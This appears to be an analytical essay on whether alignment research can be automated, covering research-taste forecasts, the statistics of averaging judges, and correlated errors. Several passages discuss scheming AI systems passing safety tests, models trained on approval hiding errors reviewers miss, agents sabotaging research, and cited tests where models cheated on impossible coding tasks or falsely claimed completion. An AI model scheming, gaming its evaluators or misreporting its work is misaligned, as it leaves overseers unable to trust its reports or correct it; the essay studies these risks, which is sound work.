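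Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, draws finer distinctions. David Africa, an alignment researcher, separates four kinds of work and gave a forecast for most of them in March 2026:

| Kind of work | Example | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a set of tests on a new model | Nearly all automated within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a test for a particular ability | Steady progress, with possible sudden jumps |
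| Formalisation | Defining deception precisely enough to test for it | AI helps perhaps twofold, with no step change within 18 months |
| Strategic judgment | Deciding which dangers the field should study | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa thinks formalisation and strategic judgment are the bottleneck. Three of the five research agendas he considered still lacked the right precise questions. He argues that as AI makes experiments cheaper, people who can choose good directions become more valuable, and that funders should stop paying mainly for people who carry out experiments.

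Africa has little evidence about the bottleneck, as he partly acknowledges. He knew of no good benchmark for formalisation, and his case on strategic judgment rests largely on nobody having claimed to have automated it. The results since then mostly fit his forecast. On problems with a score, agents have found better methods than researchers proposed, while models have barely beaten chance at choosing between proposals. But Claude Fable 5.1's success at choosing questions in political science is evidence against it. Africa also allows that taste may be a product of reasoning and search, in which case it could improve suddenly. The 18 months in his forecast run until September 2027.

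### Is judging research easier than doing it?

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and later at Anthropic, made the best-known argument for handing alignment research to AI in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022). He starts from the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. A spectator can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play, and a shopper can compare two smartphones without being able to build one. If alignment research is similar, AI can produce it while people focus on checking it.

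His evidence from academic research is the NeurIPS experiment. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and four reviews take about 12. Yet the two committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject papers, and on 94% of decisions about which papers deserved special presentation.

A lottery would have produced about 65% agreement on acceptances and rejections, so the 77% reflects a real but modest ability. The 94% is almost no evidence of ability, because each committee picked only about 3% of papers for special presentation. Two committees picking 3% at random would also agree about roughly 94% of papers, nearly always on papers both had left out. Leike also says the experiment supports his principle only for the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS, which isn't the same as being right.

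His better reply to sceptics is that if researchers can't recognise good alignment work, then alignment research done entirely by people is in trouble too, because anyone who found a solution couldn't convince the others. Carlsmith answers that people judge a colleague's work partly by what they know of the colleague. They may have good reason to believe that she was trying to find the truth and not just to impress them. Such evidence is harder to get about an AI system, so reviewers have to find more of the flaws in the work itself.

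Leike acknowledged in 2022 that checking work isn't always easier than producing it. Writing your own signature, for example, is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. He also warned that work designed to deceive may be much harder to check than honest work, though perhaps still easier to check than to produce. He left open how much easier checking is when reviewers can't safely try the work out, as with code that might attack the machine it runs on.

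He has since become more optimistic about alignment but less optimistic about evaluation. Leike (2026) reports in *Alignment is not solved* that his team spent much of 2025 on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear success criteria, and made little progress. When Anthropic published its experiment with weak supervisors later that year, Leike wrote that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate.

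He doesn't think this has to stop automation. Researchers could reframe more of their problems so that results can be scored, train models on examples of good taste, or let models try many ideas and keep the best results. He also says that decisions based on taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time. That is weak reassurance, because a team can spend a year on a research direction it chose in an afternoon.

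### Methods that need no outcomes

Several remedies for weak expert judgment work even when nobody knows the right answers. The simplest is to average several judges. By the conversion used for the hiring studies, 53% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 between two researchers' ratings. If r is the validity of one judge and a is the correlation between any two, the average of n judges has a validity of:

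r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)a)

Suppose one researcher's ratings have a hypothetical validity of 0.13. Nobody knows the true figure, but the gain from averaging doesn't depend on knowing it. Averaging the ratings of ten such researchers would raise the validity to about 0.31, more than twice as high, and adding more researchers could raise it to 0.43 at most.

Researchers can also score the parts of a proposal separately and combine the scores with a fixed rule. They might rate how important the problem is, how likely the method is to work, and how much it would cost. Equal weights would often be good enough, as they were in Dawes's studies, provided that everyone agrees whether a high score on each part counts for or against the proposal. Alignment researchers may not agree on this. One may like a proposal because it can be tested on today's models, while another may count that against it because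 the dangers they care about will come from later models.

Fitting a model to researchers' ratings carries over most directly, because Goldberg's method was meant for experts who seldom see outcomes. A funder could use such a model to screen thousands of proposals at little cost. But without outcomes, the funder could measure only one of the four quantities in the lens model equation, the judge's consistency (Rs). The funder could therefore confirm that the model was more consistent than the researchers, but not whether it was more accurate. The model would also reproduce any errors that the researchers share.

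### What a weak score is worth

A score that is not very accurate can still be useful when there are many proposals to choose from. Suppose an AI system writes 100 proposals, a panel scores them with a validity of 0.3, and both the scores and true quality follow a normal distribution. The highest of the 100 scores is, on average, 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The expected quality of the proposal with that score is 0.3 × 2.51, or about 0.75 standard deviations above the mean.

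That proposal has about a 29% chance of being in the top tenth, compared with 10% for one picked at random. The table shows the expected gain in quality, in standard deviations, for other cases.

| Validity of the score | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.62 |

Better judgment helps more than extra proposals. Raising the validity from 0.3 to 0.4 would increase the gain from 0.75 to 1.0. Achieving the same gain with a validity of 0.3 would take roughly 1,400 proposals instead of 100. The chosen proposal would also usually be far from the best of the 100. If a few exceptional ideas hold most of the value, as some researchers believe, an average gain of 0.75 is a poor guide to the chance of finding one of them.

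### Proposals written to please the score

The calculation assumes that nobody wrote the proposals with the score in mind. At a validity of 0.3, quality accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores. The rest comes from things such as fluent writing, a fashionable topic or luck in who reviewed the proposal. A model trained to earn high scores can learn to write fluently and choose fashionable topics.

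If this training doubles the spread of everything in the scores except quality, the validity falls from 0.3 to about 0.16, and the expected gain from picking the highest-scoring of 100 proposals falls from 0.75 to 0.39. The average score may still rise, so the proposals would seem to be getting better. Si and colleagues' reviewers similarly overrated AI-written ideas that nobody had yet tested.

The same pressure affects finished research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that training an AI system on human approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers miss. Suppose a model's papers contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20, only 28 errors remain, but reviewers would notice just eight of them, or 29%. Reviewers who still expect to catch 80% would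 underestimate how many they had missed.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that no person would. For example, an agent testing whether another model behaves deceptively might put the words "scheming test" in a file name that the other model can see. The error is easy to fix, but a reviewer may never think to look for it.

### Errors that many judges share

AI makes it cheap to collect a hundred opinions, but averaging removes only the errors that the judges don't share. Suppose each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

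[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As n grows, the second part shrinks towards zero while the first part stays the same. The table shows how much of a single judge's error variance remains.

| Number of judges | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 82% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% | 80% |

If judges' errors correlate at 0.3, averaging a hundred judges leaves about 31% of a single judge's error variance, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Ten judges whose errors correlate at only 0.1 would leave 19%, so a small varied panel can be more accurate than a large uniform one. Copies of one model share their training data and their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so their errors may be very highly correlated. Models from different companies, or people from different fields, would probably improve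 a panel more than extra copies would.

When outcomes are available, researchers can estimate ρ by checking whether judges are wrong about the same cases. Without outcomes, it is hard to tell whether judges agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. Unanimous agreement among AI reviewers is therefore weak evidence about a proposal unless there is an independent reason to think their errors differ.

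Varied tests help for the same reason that varied judges do. When Chen and colleagues gave their agents one benchmark to improve instead of several, the agents' methods did not generalise.

Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's co-authors, raised the problem of shared errors in a comment on Leike's January post. He argued that science is trustworthy because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that a field that relies on one model or a few similar ones would lose this protection. People can't simply check the judgment calls either, because research is full of them, down to which results to plot and which patterns to mention.

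Leike agreed that shared errors are a worry. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could spot these errors and tell the models to avoid them. He also thought most of the small judgment calls don't matter much. But human evaluation catches only the errors people can notice, and Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with errors people would miss.

### Misleading safety assessments without sabotage

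Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to study the next. The research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the chance that the new system is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. If the estimate is low enough, the developers deploy the system, and it helps to assess its successor. Many warnings about this plan concern agents that deliberately sabotage the research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even without sabotage, the assessment could be confident and badly wrong.

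Developers can't put a powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about how the powerful system would behave.

The other reason is that the pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new system is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the system has a 50% chance of being a schemer before any tests. Each paper reports a test that an honest system always passes and a scheming one passes half the time, and the system passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%.

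Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and that if it is, a scheming system would pass every test. The chance that the system is scheming is then about 9%, roughly 90 times higher than before. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would leave it at 9%.

The lessons from simple formulas don't carry over to safety assessments. Equal weights work well for ranking applicants or proposals, because a ranking can be good even if the scores mean nothing in themselves. A safety assessment has to get the actual probability roughly right, and that probability depends heavily on how the pieces of evidence are related.

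Other sciences recover from such mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, but their mistake didn't stop anyone from running the experiments that, along with Einstein's theory of relativity, led physicists to abandon the idea. If a safety assessment is wrong, people may discover it only after they have deployed a dangerous system. Alignment research may lack what *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) calls "safe outcome-based feedback", the chance to try something, see what happens and adjust. Researchers who make AI more powerful usually have this feedback, so AI may automate their work sooner than alignment research.

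Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but offer little evidence of how often it would. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of attempts to have finished. Those tests show that models produce misleading work, but the testers caught it. Human alignment research also contains shared assumptions and unnoticed errors, and nobody has measured whether alignment research done by AI contains more of them. The calculation about the ten papers would be the same if people had written all ten.

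Chen and colleagues accept the concern for work that is hard to supervise but argue that their experiment avoids it, because it tests methods against a benchmark instead of relying on a fallible person's judgment. This is a good answer for the methods, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks and decide what they reveal about a system in use. In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

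### Substitutes for the missing outcomes

Researchers can create some of the outcomes that alignment lacks. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from a finished research project that is too recent to be in their training data, then comparing what the agents do next with what the researchers did and found. Researchers could also take questions that a specialist can answer reliably and other people can't, and use the specialist's answers to test whether a procedure, such as a debate between two AI systems, helps non-specialists judge better. To test how well agents combine related evidence, researchers could have them forecast sets of events that influence one another.

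Carlsmith would start with the work that is easiest to check. Once AI can do empirical alignment research as well as the best people, it could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of evaluating research, and some of what it learned would apply to conceptual questions. He thinks AI may get that far without major conceptual advances, though he isn't sure.

Both approaches depend on skill transferring from questions with known answers to questions without them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design a better test. If the existing tests miss some kinds of dishonesty, the model may learn to miss them too. Researchers can't check directly whether the skill has transferred, because they would have to score the model on the task they don't know how to score. They would need either a theory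 that predicts when skills transfer or a better way of judging the task.

Breaking the task into smaller questions may help with the judging. People could answer each question and combine the answers, which is close to scoring the parts of a proposal separately. But some questions will still require judgment, such as how well the results of an experiment on a weaker model apply to a stronger one. Existing methods also can't properly combine answers whose errors are related. Bowkis and colleagues therefore suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check thoroughly. Another agent would then try to predict the original findings from those studies, and the condensing would be scored on how accurate the predictions are.

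Pfau expects a further difficulty if automation succeeds. Experienced researchers struggle to put into words their sense of which directions are productive, and an agent that does many papers' worth of work in a week could develop a much richer sense than theirs. People would then have to let a taste they can't understand direct the research, or give up much of the speed that automation offers. They can judge how far to trust a weather forecaster or a chess player from past results, but for the highest-stakes alignment judgments, those results may not exist when people have to choose.
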